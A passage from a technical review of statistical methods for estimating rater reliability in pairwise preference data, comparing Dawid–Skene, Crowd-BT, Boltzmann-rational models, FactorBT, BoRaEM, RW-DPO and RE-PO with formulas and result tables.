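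Reversing all the eigenvector's signs gives an equally good fit, so the sign ambiguity remains. The method also finds the edges only up to a common factor, which is enough to rank the raters. Finding the accuracies themselves requires $b$, as *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) explains in applying an extension of the method to particle-collider data. In preference comparisons, a developer who assigns the names A and B at random knows that $b$ is close to zero.

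Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. For raters near chance, the log-odds weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is approximately twice the edge, so the two kinds of weight nearly coincide. For a rater with accuracy 0.9, the approximation gives 1.6 instead of 2.2, so five raters with accuracy 0.6 can outvote this rater, whereas log-odds weights would require six. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may be suboptimal when one rater is much better than the rest.

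They tested the ranking on 100 simulated classifiers that labelled 600 items, with accuracies spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The most accurate classifier had the largest entry in at least 80 percent of runs and was among the top five in more than 99 percent. They then combined 33 machine-learning classifiers on each of 17 real datasets. On every dataset, EM did at least as well when started from the spectral weights as when started from a majority vote. The difference was largest where the typical classifier barely beat chance, and on three of those datasets starting from the majority vote led EM to a poor solution.

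*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies the method to preferences between clips of a simulated robot's movements. It assumes that raters err independently and that a majority share one idea of good behaviour. Every rater in its simulated crowds of 7 to 15 answers every comparison, which is rare in real preference datasets.

### Starting values for EM

Pairwise statistics are not enough for the full Dawid–Skene model. With two labels, A and B, and three raters, the model has seven unknowns: two accuracies for each rater and the share of items for which A is correct. The raters' average answers and pairwise covariances supply only six numbers. The seventh comes from how often all three raters answer A.

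Zhang and colleagues use such three-way statistics to find starting values for EM. They divide the raters into three groups, average the answers within each group, and recover a confusion matrix for each group from the joint frequencies. They then estimate each rater's matrix from how that rater's answers vary with another group's average. The method requires each group to give the correct label more often, on average, than any particular wrong one, but individual raters may be poor. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of EM from these starting values reaches the best possible rate of convergence, up to a logarithmic factor.

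For one-coin raters, they start from the three-rater formula instead. Their guarantee requires a number of comparisons that grows with the inverse sixth power of the third-best rater's distance from chance, so halving that distance multiplies the requirement by 64. Having three good raters therefore greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, even in a large crowd of poor ones.

The table shows the percentage of labels that each method got wrong in their experiments. The simulated data have 100 raters with accuracies between 0.3 and 0.9. The last column shows results for an earlier spectral algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues that does not use EM.

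| Data | Answers per item | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start | Spectral, no EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20 | 18.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 27.8 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 49.1 |
| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 43.0 |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | – |
| Web search results | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | – |

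EM beat the majority vote in every case, but the spectral start made almost no difference to EM's final result. The spectral start is mainly useful for the proof and for protection in cases like those where Parisi and colleagues saw EM fail when started from the majority vote. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) argues that with two labels an analyst can skip EM and still match the best rate. The last column shows that this depends on the algorithm and on how closely the data follow the model.

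### How quickly does the error fall?

Gao and Zhou studied the one-coin model and proved that the share of wrong labels falls exponentially with the number of raters $J$. Slightly simplified, their bound is

$$\text{share of wrong labels}\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{J}{2}\max\{\bar\nu,\,D\}\Big),\qquad \bar\nu=\frac1J\sum_j(2p_j-1)^2,\quad D=(2\bar\mu-1)\ln\frac{\bar\mu}{1-\bar\mu}.$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average accuracy after reversing the answers of any raters who are worse than chance. Doubling the number of raters squares the bound. Each additional rater cuts the bound by about a third if every rater has accuracy 0.8, but by only 4 percent if every rater has accuracy 0.6.

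$D$ is larger than $\bar\nu$ when raters are similar, and smaller when a few experts are mixed with many guessers. In a crowd of 100 with 5 raters who are always right and 95 who guess, $\bar\nu$ is ten times $D$. A majority vote in this crowd is right only about 70 percent of the time, but a method that identified the five experts would make no errors.

Gao and Zhou also prove that, in the worst case, no method's error can fall faster than exponentially, so Dawid–Skene has the best possible kind of rate, or is minimax optimal. But the factor in the exponent is ½ in the upper bound and 6 or 8 in the lower bound, so a developer can't use the theorems to work out how many raters to hire.

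The conditions also require every rater to answer every comparison and a very large number of comparisons. For sixty raters with accuracy 0.8, the explicit conditions hold with two million comparisons but not with one million. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and EM works on far smaller datasets.

Gao and Zhou's starting values also require one label to be more common than the other, because they come from how often each rater answers "1". In preference data, they fail when the developer randomises which response is called A, because every one-coin rater then answers A half the time, whatever their accuracy. Starting values based on agreement between raters don't have this problem.

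When the conditions hold, the estimated accuracies are about as precise as if the analyst had the answer key, because so many raters answer each comparison that its label is almost certain. For a rater with accuracy 0.8 who answers 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would be 0.013. With three answers per comparison, adding comparisons still improves the accuracy estimates, but individual labels stay uncertain unless those comparisons get more answers.

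### Shared errors

All of these results assume conditional independence. Suppose three raters each have accuracy 0.8, but raters 2 and 3 often make the same mistakes because both choose the longer output when unsure. Raters 2 and 3 agree with each other 90 percent of the time, and each agrees with rater 1 68 percent of the time. The values of $c$ are then 0.8, 0.36 and 0.36, and the three-rater formula gives accuracies of 0.70 for rater 1 and 0.95 for the other two. The log-odds weights would be 0.85 for rater 1 and 2.9 for raters 2 and 3, although all three are equally accurate. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the sampling error in these estimates but not the bias.

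Three raters can't expose the problem, because three agreement rates nearly always have some solution for three accuracies. Four raters have six agreement rates, which leaves two checks:

$$c_{12}c_{34}=c_{13}c_{24}=c_{14}c_{23}.$$

If we add a fourth, independent rater with accuracy 0.8 to the example, the three products are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.29, so the model clearly doesn't fit. With many raters, the analyst can check whether one eigenvalue dominates. Parisi and colleagues found that the leading eigenvalue made up more than 80 percent of the total in the datasets where errors were nearly independent, but averaged 51 percent where many classifiers were close to chance or worse. Colluding raters also add a second large eigenvalue.

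These checks can detect a shared habit only if some raters don't have it. If every rater chose the longer output, apart from random slips, the model would fit perfectly, but its latent label would indicate which output was longer.

### Difficulty and specialists

Varying difficulty also makes errors correlated, even if raters never influence one another. Suppose every rater is always right on half the comparisons and has accuracy 0.6 on the other half. The average accuracy is 0.8, but the average of $c$ is $(1+0.04)/2=0.52$, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 0.86. When difficulty affects all raters equally, this inflates the estimates but does not change the ranking. Parisi and colleagues note that items on which everyone agrees, and items on which everyone guesses, do not help rank raters.

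Dawid–Skene makes more serious errors when raters are specialists. Gao and Zhou describe an example by Nihar Shah with two kinds of item, one of them rare, and two equal groups of raters. Each group has accuracy 0.8 on a different kind and guesses on the other. In reward learning, the groups might be programmers and nurses who judge 9,900 comparisons about code and 100 about medicine. Dawid–Skene estimates reliability almost entirely from the code comparisons, so it rates the programmers as reliable and the nurses as guessing. It then relies on the programmers for the medical comparisons too.

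Gao and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 0.3, the number of errors in large datasets of this kind is at least an eighth of the number of rare items. A majority vote counts both groups equally, and its error falls exponentially with the number of raters. Separate weights for each subject would be an obvious remedy, but the analyst would have to know or infer the subjects. When Gao and Zhou wrote, it was an open problem whether a method that infers each rater's specialism has any guarantee.

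### Few shared comparisons

When a rater has given few answers, the estimate of their reliability is imprecise even if the model is exactly right. With an answer key and 20 comparisons, the standard error is 0.09 for a rater with accuracy 0.8. An estimate one standard error too high gives a log-odds weight of 2.1, and an estimate one standard error too low gives 0.9. The uncertainty is greater without a key.

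The number of comparisons that two raters share falls quickly as the pool grows. If three raters drawn at random from a pool of 40 answer each of 10,000 comparisons, any two raters share about 38 of them. With 227 raters, the number in MultiPref's training portion, two raters would share about one. EM and the spectral method can still combine information from many pairs of raters who share few comparisons, but Parisi and colleagues warn that their analysis assumes a very large set of items, and that sparse data may call for other ways of fitting the matrix.

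Recovering reliability also depends on which raters judge the same comparisons. If English-speaking and Spanish-speaking raters never share a comparison, the data split into two groups, each with its own sign ambiguity, so the average rater must be better than chance within each group.

### One answer per comparison

With only one answer per comparison, the only check on it is the model's own prediction. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to estimate a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each comparison while they train the language model. Their method, RW-DPO, assigns the recorded answer the probability

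$$w_i\,\sigma(d_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the score gap in favour of the output that the rater chose. At $w_i=1$ this is ordinary DPO. At ½ the comparison has no influence, and at 0 the method treats the answer as reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the answer.

RW-DPO weights labels rather than raters. It doesn't track whether two doubtful answers came from the same person, so it can't accumulate evidence about that person. Luo and colleagues point out that a single answer isn't enough to determine a weight strictly between 0 and 1, which requires repeated answers or some further structure. Assuming that all of a rater's answers share the same accuracy would provide such structure.

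Most flipped labels are hard to find even when the true scores are known. If a label has a 50 percent prior chance of being flipped, the best possible test misclassifies it with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the score gap between the two outputs. This error rate is 27 percent for a gap of 1 and 5 percent for a gap of 3. Luo and colleagues prove that gaps slightly above $\ln n$ are enough to identify every flip among $n$ comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, the required gap is about 10, at which the better output wins 99.995 percent of the time. If a fixed share of the comparisons are close calls, no method can find every flip, because a flipped answer to a close call looks like an ordinary difference of judgment.

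The sign ambiguity arises here too, because reversing every label and replacing every $w_i$ with $1-w_i$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit and penalizes each reversal, so it converges to the solution that treats most of the labels as correct. If the flips follow a pattern that distorts the first fit, for instance because raters consistently get one kind of comparison wrong, the method tends to stay near the wrong preference.

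Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO in simulations where the flipped labels were known. When only clear-cut comparisons were flipped, those with a gap of at least 3.5, it flagged 95 percent of the flipped labels and 0.8 percent of the correct ones. With random flips, its relative error in estimating the preference was 0.381, compared with 0.632 for DPO. But a simpler model with one error rate for all comparisons reached 0.385, so most of the gain came from allowing for errors and very little from identifying the wrong labels. All the methods were tuned on comparisons with correct labels, so the test used a partial answer key.

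They then randomly flipped some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. A separate reward model compared its outputs with those of a model that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50 percent means the two models did equally well. PLC-DPO is a competing method that corrects labels. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test comparisons that the trained model ranks correctly.

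| Labels flipped | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, PLC-DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

RW-DPO's win rate held up as more preference labels were flipped, while DPO's fell steadily. Finding the flipped labels probably doesn't explain this. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 percent of them, along with 11 to 13 percent of the other labels, and at best half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO spread its corrections almost evenly over flipped and unflipped labels, yet did just as well. RW-DPO was also worse than DPO at predicting the unflipped preferences, and the difference was largest when 30 percent of the labels were flipped.

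## How are rater reliability and rewards estimated from comparisons?

RW-DPO doesn't estimate rater reliability, and Dawid–Skene can estimate it only if several raters judge the same pair. An analyst can avoid both limits by giving each item a score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and each rater a single reliability parameter.

Suppose several raters preferred essay A to essay B, several preferred B to C, and only one rater compared A with C. Dawid–Skene gives the pair A–C its own latent label, and one answer isn't enough to tell whether the rater was right. A model that gives each essay a score already places A well above C based on the other raters' answers. If the rater chose C, that lowers their estimated reliability, even though nobody else judged the pair.

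The *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* dataset (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021), also known as FaceAge, contains 250,249 pairs of photographs of people. For each pair, one of 4,091 crowdworkers judged which person was older. Dawid–Skene would have to infer a latent label for each pair from a single answer, whereas a score model needs only 9,150 scores, one per photograph, and each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons.

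When the number of answers is fixed, having several raters compare the same pair can make the ranking less accurate. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) simulated 100 raters who gave 4,000 answers about 100 items. When each answer concerned a different pair, the paper's method put 95.5 percent of all item pairs in the right order. This fell to 89.3 percent with ten answers on each of 400 pairs, and to 79.3 percent with twenty answers on each of 200 pairs. The correlation between estimated and true rater reliability was above 0.95 in all three cases.

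This works only if all the items lie on one scale and each item appears in several comparisons. Language model outputs often appear in only one or two comparisons, always against other outputs for the same prompt. In that case, one comparison can help estimate the scores of outputs in other comparisons only through a reward model that computes scores from the text.

### Two kinds of unreliable rater

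Chen and colleagues called their model Crowd-BT. Let $d$ be the score of item $i$ minus the score of item $j$. Rater $k$ reports the Bradley–Terry choice with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite choice otherwise:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\eta_k\,\sigma(d)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d).$$

At $\eta=1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, at ½ the rater guesses, and at 0 the rater reports the opposite of every choice. RW-DPO uses the same formula with a separate weight for each comparison, whereas Crowd-BT uses one $\eta$ for all of a rater's answers.

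Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, start from how a rater perceives the items. Each time, the rater sees an item's true score plus some random noise, and chooses the item that seems better. Careful raters have less noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms is logistic, and the result is

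$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\sigma(\beta_k d).$$

Jin and colleagues call this the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model, and others call it the Boltzmann-rational model. A rater with $\beta=0$ guesses, and a rater with a larger $\beta$ chooses the higher-scored item more reliably. A rater with a negative $\beta$ tends to choose the lower-scored item, whether from malice or from a sincere difference in taste, which a later section discusses.

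Crowd-BT resembles the one-coin model for latent labels, because a rater is equally likely to reverse a choice on every pair. The Boltzmann model resembles GLAD, another latent-label model, because the size of the score gap corresponds to the easiness parameter in GLAD.

The table shows how often three raters choose the better item. The first follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly ($\eta=1$ or $\beta=1$).

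| Score gap | Reference rater | Crowd-BT, $\eta=0.8$ | Boltzmann, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

On close pairs, the two unreliable raters are almost indistinguishable. On easy pairs, the Crowd-BT rater still errs one time in five, while the Boltzmann rater almost never does. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who misclick or don't read, while the Boltzmann model suits those who read carefully but can't see fine differences.

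The choice of model also affects how far an error moves the scores. Suppose a rater chooses the worse item when the estimated gap in scores is 4. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the log-likelihood gradient that shrinks the gap has size 0.98. It falls to 0.44 in the Boltzmann model with $\beta=0.5$, and to only 0.05 in Crowd-BT with $\eta=0.8$. Crowd-BT attributes such a blatant error to a slip by the rater. Under the Boltzmann model, the rater should rarely make this error, so it suggests that the gap is smaller than estimated.

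The same answers can even make a rater look better than chance by one estimate and worse by the other. Suppose a rater chooses the better item on seven pairs with a gap of 1 and the worse item on three pairs with a gap of 3. With the scores held fixed, the best-fitting $\eta$ is 0.56, slightly better than chance. The best-fitting $\beta$ is −0.12, slightly worse than chance, because each error counts in proportion to its gap. A developer would give the rater's answers a small positive weight under the first estimate but reverse them under the second.

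Chen and colleagues objected to an earlier model of the second kind, which described each rater by the amount of noise in their answers. Adding noise can reduce a rater to guessing but can't make them reliably wrong, so the model confused spammers with malicious raters. Jin and colleagues fixed this by allowing negative values. They argue that Chen and colleagues' model, Crowd-BT, does not extend easily beyond pairs, while their own model also covers rankings of several items, which would suit rankings like InstructGPT's.

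Jin and colleagues found little difference between the Boltzmann model and Crowd-BT when they simulated nine raters comparing 20 items, with answers generated from the Boltzmann model itself. They measured Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With three reliable raters ($\beta=10$), six poor ones ($\beta=0.25$) and many comparisons, the Boltzmann model scored 0.964, Crowd-BT 0.962 and plain Bradley–Terry 0.879. When all nine raters were equally good, plain Bradley–Terry did as well as the other two.

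They also asked 199 crowdworkers which of two countries had more people. The Boltzmann model scored 0.790, Crowd-BT 0.771 and plain Bradley–Terry 0.752. There were only 15 countries and 105 possible pairs, so each model put just one more pair in the right order than the next.

### Raters who favour a side or a brand

Neither parameter can describe a rater who favours the left side of the screen. If the items are placed left and right at random, Crowd-BT should estimate $\eta$ near ½ for a rater who always clicks left, and ignore that rater's answers. That is appropriate for someone who never looks at the items, but many raters click out of habit only when they are tired or unsure.

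FactorBT, introduced by Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, separates the habit from the judgment. It gives rater $k$ a probability $a_k$ of answering from the content, and otherwise lets irrelevant features decide:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=a_k\,\sigma(d)+(1-a_k)\,\sigma(b_k\cdot x).$$

The list $x$ records features such as which item was on the left, and $b_k$ measures how strongly each feature attracts the rater. Suppose a rater answers from the content 80 percent of the time and picks the left item the other 20 percent. At a gap of 1, this rater chooses the better item 78 percent of the time when it is on the left and 58 percent when it is on the right. FactorBT can attribute this difference to position instead of the items, but it can account only for features that the analyst recorded.

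Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on judgments of which of two texts was harder to read, and added simulated raters who always chose the first text. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy stayed stable, even when there were as many simulated raters as real ones. Crowd-BT was less stable, probably because each simulated rater gave only about 22 answers. A rater who always chooses the first text can easily be right on 14 of 22 pairs by luck and appear more reliable than someone guessing at random.

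Bugakova and colleagues' other tests were less clear-cut. They asked workers to compare search results from Google and Yandex, the company that ran both the study and the crowdsourcing platform. When they added a mixture of raters who always chose the left side and raters who always chose Yandex, Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT, even though Crowd-BT does not model bias. They left this result for further study.

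### Fitting the models

As in EM, the analyst alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the raters' reliabilities. Chen and colleagues find the best scores for fixed reliabilities, then the best reliabilities for fixed scores, and repeat. Jin and colleagues take only a small step on one before switching to the other.

If an item has won every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its score grows, so no finite score maximizes it. The same happens when one group of items has won every comparison against the rest. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that has one win and one loss against every real item, which keeps all the scores finite.

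The sign ambiguity of the latent-class models also remains. Reversing every score and every $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does reversing every score and replacing every $\eta$ with $1-\eta$. The starting values usually determine the direction of the scores. Chen and colleagues start from $\eta=1$ for every rater, which assumes that raters are better than chance on average. They compared this with starting from each rater's accuracy on five gold questions. The table shows the percentage of item pairs ordered correctly.

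| Raters' average accuracy | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from $\eta=1$ | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 83% | 89.0 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| 67% | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 33% | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 17% | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

When most raters were wrong, Crowd-BT without gold questions did worse than the plain model because it recovered the ranking well but in reverse order. Five gold questions per rater corrected this. At 50 percent average accuracy, the ranking was about equally likely to come out correct or reversed, and the plain model's 54.2 percent suggests that this sample slightly favored the correct order.

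Chen and colleagues also used the estimates to decide which rater should judge which pair next. For every possible choice, they calculated how much they expected the answer to change their beliefs about the two items and the rater. When they ignored the expected change in their beliefs about the rater, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because poor raters kept receiving new pairs. On real judgments of reading difficulty, they report reaching 90 percent of the best accuracy with 3 percent of the labelling cost.

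### BoRaEM

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fit the Boltzmann model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. The M-step in Dawid–Skene only requires counting, but BoRaEM's is harder because the model uses the logistic function, and no formula gives the best scores directly.

BoRaEM gets around this by adding a random variable to each comparison, drawn from a Pólya–Gamma distribution. The variable is a mathematical device and doesn't represent any property of the rater or the items. If its value were known, the log-probability of the answer would be a parabola, whose maximum is easy to find. Averaging over all its possible values gives back the logistic function exactly, so adding the variable doesn't change the model.

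The E-step replaces each extra variable with its expected value under the current estimates. Let $d_i$ now be the score of the item the rater chose in comparison $i$ minus the score of the item they rejected, so that it is negative when the rater chose the lower-scored item. The expected value is

$$\kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\beta d_i/2)}{2\beta d_i},$$

or ¼ when $\beta d_i=0$. This sets the curvature of the parabola. The M-step then has a direct formula for each rater, with the sums covering only that rater's comparisons:

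$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2}.$$

The numerator adds the gaps on which the rater agreed with the current scores and subtracts those on which they disagreed. For a rater who has judged ten pairs, all with a gap of 1, and chosen the higher-scoring item seven times, the numerator is $7-3=4$. Starting from $\beta=0.8$, the first update gives 0.842 and the second gives 0.847, which matches the final value to three decimal places. When all the reliabilities are fixed, the best scores solve a set of linear equations. The M-step alternates between updating the reliabilities and solving for the scores until both stop changing, and then the E-step computes new curvatures.

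In practice, BoRaEM also pulls each $\beta$ towards zero, which matters most for raters with few answers, so a new rater starts with almost no influence. For the rater above, the first update becomes 0.59 instead of 0.84. With 70 correct answers out of 100, the first update would be 0.81.

The scores also need a fixed scale, because doubling every score and halving every $\beta$ gives the same probabilities. After each round, BoRaEM shifts the scores to an average of zero, rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1, and adjusts every $\beta$ to compensate. Shejole and colleagues define $\beta=1$ as a perfect rater, but after this rescaling $\beta$ also depends on how far apart the items are. An estimate of 0.6 can therefore be compared with other raters' estimates from the same data, but not with estimates from another dataset.

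The closed-form updates make BoRaEM fast. On FaceAge it took 6.6 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for the method of Jin and colleagues and 138 for Crowd-BT. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) had already derived closed-form EM updates for a Bradley–Terry model with rater quality.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

As with Dawid–Skene, no round of EM can lower the likelihood. Shejole and colleagues also show that the estimates approach a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, any local optimum of the M-step in a single round lies within a calculable distance of that step's best solution.

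A sequence of nearly optimal steps can still lead to a local maximum, so the final estimates aren't guaranteed to have the highest possible likelihood, let alone to be close to the true scores and reliabilities.

The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. Every score must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect rater would choose the better item at most 55 percent of the time. BoRaEM itself rescales the scores to be about ten times larger. The theorem assumes that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Each rater must therefore judge fewer different pairs than there are items, so the total across raters is less than the number of raters times the number of items. But the constants in the proof require millions of times that product. If those constants are taken literally, randomly drawn comparisons could hardly meet both conditions.

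Jin and colleagues' theorem does concern the true scores and reliabilities, but it requires starting values already close to them. They describe finding such values with a provable method as an open problem. The evidence for either method is therefore mainly experimental.

### Results on faces and reading difficulty

Shejole and colleagues compared the methods on FaceAge and on a version of Chen and colleagues' reading data with 472 texts, 624 raters and 11,763 comparisons. The table also includes BARP, a model in which raters may favour one group of items, such as men's faces. Accuracy is again the share of item pairs in the right order.

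| Method | Accuracy on FaceAge | Accuracy on reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Boltzmann model, fitted as in Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, reliability estimates gained at most 0.2 percentage points. One reason is that Pavlichenko and Ustalov had already removed many of the unreliable raters. They admitted only workers in the top half of the platform's ranking, then mixed in 200 gold questions about people more than 20 years apart in age and removed workers who failed them. These questions catch raters who make mistakes on easy pairs. Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann model differ most in how they treat such raters, so it is not surprising that the two models finished within 0.04 points of each other.

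Some of the remaining errors probably come from the photographs. If a 50-year-old looks 40, careful raters will agree on the wrong answer, and no reliability weight can correct it. Raters may also have biases about groups, either shared or different. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses BARP to estimate each FaceAge rater's gender bias and relates it to the rater's errors on same-gender and different-gender pairs.

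The gain on reading difficulty was larger, at 1.6 points for BoRaEM and 2.0 for Crowd-BT. On a slightly larger version of the data, Chen and colleagues had found a similar gain for Crowd-BT, from 68.2 to 69.8 percent. They also fitted the plain model to the majority vote on each pair. This discards the evidence in split votes, and it lowered accuracy to 67.0 percent.

The evidence that modelling raters helps is stronger than the evidence that either family is better. On the same reading data, Jin and colleagues found the Boltzmann model slightly ahead of Crowd-BT (Kendall's tau of 0.376 against 0.374), while Shejole and colleagues found Crowd-BT ahead (0.378 against 0.369). With about 20 answers per rater, such differences can easily come from small choices about cleaning the data or restraining extreme scores.

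Raters in both datasets can also be checked against an external answer. FaceAge records each person's age, and the texts have standard reading levels, so a rater who disagrees with the estimated order may be wrong. Judgments of which chatbot answer is better usually can't be checked this way. The experiments support using these models to reduce error, but they don't test the models on raters with different preferences.

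### Adding spammers and removing data

To test the methods with worse raters, Shejole and colleagues added simulated raters to both datasets, where they made up as much as 44.4 percent of the enlarged crowd. Some chose at random, some always favoured one position, and some were designed to give the wrong answer. In a final test, the researchers mixed all three types equally.

The gains from modelling reliability grew with the share of spammers. On FaceAge, BoRaEM and the other Boltzmann-type methods lost the least accuracy, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry and BARP lost much of theirs. Deliberate errors harm the plain model most. Even if every original rater were always right, a crowd with 44.4 percent adversaries would favour the correct item by only 11 percentage points. A model that identifies the adversaries can reverse their answers and use them as evidence.

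Simulated spammers are easier to identify than most real ones, because each follows a single rule throughout. A person who reads the first twenty pairs carefully and then answers the rest without reading them has no single $\beta$ or $\eta$, so the estimate would average over the two periods.

Estimating reliability can also make the ranking worse. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 raters and 100 items, with every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so no rater was worse than chance. When comparisons were scarce, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the method of Jin and colleagues. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per rater, which is far too few to tell whether a rater was careful or lucky.

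In another simulation they drew $\beta$ uniformly between −1 and 1, and the three reliability models did much better than the plain one. This result needs more caution because adversaries were as common as good raters, so the answers contained almost no information about which end of the ranking was the top. Shejole and colleagues also report that BoRaEM performs identically on FaceAge whether it starts from a positive $\beta$ or its negative. The likelihood's symmetry can explain an equally good fit, but the mirror-image solution ranks every item backwards, so either something else in the procedure restored the direction or the evaluation did not penalise a reversed ranking.

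## Does reliability weighting improve trained models?

The methods in the last section were tested on how well they ranked faces and texts. Developers also want to know whether better estimates of rater reliability produce a better language model. Several recent methods use such estimates in training, and their papers report higher benchmark scores, usually by a few percentage points. It is much less clear that these gains come from distinguishing between more and less reliable raters.

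### A target probability for each answer

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, applies the Crowd-BT formula to language-model training. As before, $\eta_k$ is the chance that rater $k$ reports the noise-free preference. A latent variable $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ matches the noise-free preference and 0 otherwise.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the language model currently gives to the recorded choice. In DPO this is $\sigma(d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the score gap in favour of the output that the rater chose. In the E-step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is correct:

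$$w_i=P(z_i=1\mid\text{answer})=\frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k+(1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)},\qquad \ln\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}=d_i+\ln\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}.$$

The second form adds the model's score gap to the rater's log-odds weight from Dawid–Skene. Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability of only 0.2. If the rater has reliability 0.9, $w_i$ is $0.18/(0.18+0.08)\approx0.69$, so the choice is still probably correct, but with reliability 0.6 it falls to $0.12/(0.12+0.32)\approx0.27$.

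In the M-step, the language model minimises

$$L=-\sum_i\big[w_i\ln p_i+(1-w_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Each term is smallest when $p_i=w_i$, so the weight is the target for $p_i$. In RW-DPO, by contrast, a comparison with a weight of ½ has no effect on training. The negative gradient with respect to the score gap is $w_i-p_i$, and a positive value moves the model towards the recorded choice.

| Rater's reliability | $w$ if the model gives the choice 0.2 | Push | $w$ if the model gives the choice 0.8 | Push |
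|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.73 | −0.07 |

For the rater with reliability 0.6, 73 percent of the weight in the loss goes to the opposite choice. Training still moves the model slightly towards the recorded choice, because the model already gives the opposite choice a higher probability, 80 percent. Cao and colleagues describe a weight near zero as flipping the direction of training, but the direction reverses only if the rater's estimated reliability is below one half. Above that, RE-PO only weakens the effect of a suspicious answer.

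RE-PO can greatly reduce the effect of a label that is probably wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a single number that classified a text. The recorded winner gave the right number and then invented a long series of further problems, several with wrong answers, while the loser gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO put the probability that the label was correct at 0.037. If the reliability estimate was 0.9 at that point, the gradient from this pair was about thirty times smaller than in ordinary DPO.

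The M-step also sets each rater's reliability to the average $w_i$ of that rater's answers. Recomputing this average over the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so RE-PO keeps a running estimate. After each small batch, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha=0.1$ of the way towards the rater's average in that batch. For example, if a rater's estimate is 0.9 and their only answer in the batch has $w_i=0.27$, the estimate drops to 0.84. If a rater has one answer per batch, the running estimate is about as precise as an average of 19 answers.

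### Grading raters with the model's own predictions

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the reliability update converges to each rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated language model, whose probabilities already match the noise-free preferences. It also requires the model's preference probability to differ from 0.5 on at least one pair.

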